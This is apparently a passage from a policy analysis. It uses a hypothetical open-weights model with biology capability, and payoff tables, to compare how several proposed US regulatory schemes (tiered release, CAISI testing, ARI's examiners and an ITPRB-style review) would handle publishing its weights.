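The sponsor's summary describes no similar assessment of the dangers of American models. The omission makes little sense for biological risk, because an attacker can use a model from any country. If Congress adopted both the bill and OpenAI's plan, the Commerce Department would have a conflict of interest, because CAISI, which is part of the department, would be testing models that the department had to promote. Funding agencies have the same conflict when they review pathogen research that they asked for.

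### One model under each scheme

A hypothetical American developer spends $40 million a year on training and has used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model that is slightly better at biology than any existing open model. Hospitals like the model because they can run it on their own computers and keep patients' records private.

Suppose the model offers 30 units of benefit beyond what existing open models provide, but also raises the chance of a biological disaster that would do 10,000 units of harm. The evaluators' best estimate is that it raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points, but their test results are consistent with anything from 0.1 to 0.5. The developer could publish the weights, withhold the model, or give access only to vetted hospitals, which would keep two-thirds of the benefit and a tenth of the risk.

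| Increase in the chance of disaster | Publish the weights | Vetted access only | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | +20 | +19 | 0 |
| 0.2 points | +10 | +18 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | −20 | +15 | 0 |

On the best estimate, publishing the weights is better than withholding the model, but vetted access is better than either. A reviewer that could only approve or reject publication could not choose it. Vetted access might be worth less than estimated to small hospitals, which could find the vetting slow or have to send records to the developer's servers.

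The next table shows what each scheme would probably do. The last column covers a hypothetical model with the same abilities and risk, made by a large company that has claimed antitrust protection. The company trained the model less efficiently, which put it above both of ARI's thresholds.

| Scheme | Mid-sized developer | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Vetted access until the developer shows that publication is safe | The same |
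| Antitrust trade | No review, so the developer may publish | Publication only if the model passes |
| ARI's examiners | No review, so the developer may publish | Publication only if the company meets federal standards |
| CAISI testing | Probably no review, so the developer may publish | A test, after which the company may publish |
| AI version of the ITPRB | A review that weighs benefits against risks | The same |

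The mid-sized developer could probably publish without review under three of the five schemes. The antitrust trade wouldn't apply because the developer has little reason to claim the protection, and ARI's plan wouldn't apply because the developer is too small. OpenAI's plan probably wouldn't cover it either, since the developer's model is well behind the best closed ones. Europe's lower threshold would cover the model, but the developer still wouldn't need permission to publish.

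ARI has a good reason to exempt smaller developers, since a full examination could cost them a large part of their budget. But it accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capability. Until then, a cheap biology test could identify the few small developers whose models need closer examination.

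The large company would get different answers because the schemes treat doubt differently. The tiered scheme would keep the weights private, since the tests cannot rule out an increase of 0.5 points. CAISI might reach the same view of the evidence, but the company could still publish. ARI's examiners could stop the release if the model broke a federal standard, however much hospitals wanted it. An AI version of the ITPRB could take the hospitals into account and recommend vetted access, but the company would have to comply only if Congress had made the recommendation binding.

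Under the Business Software Alliance's approach, both developers could publish, and each hospital would be responsible for how it used the model. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would go further and have the Commerce Department encourage hospitals to adopt the model. If a Chinese company published an identical model, the department would have to assess whether the Chinese model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

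The Wilson Center's argument could change which choice is best. Suppose DNA screening and the need for laboratory skills stop half of the attackers whom the evaluators expected to succeed. The best estimate then falls from 0.2 points to 0.1, and publishing the weights becomes slightly better than vetted access. A reviewer would therefore need to know how well those protections work, and can't learn that by testing only the model.
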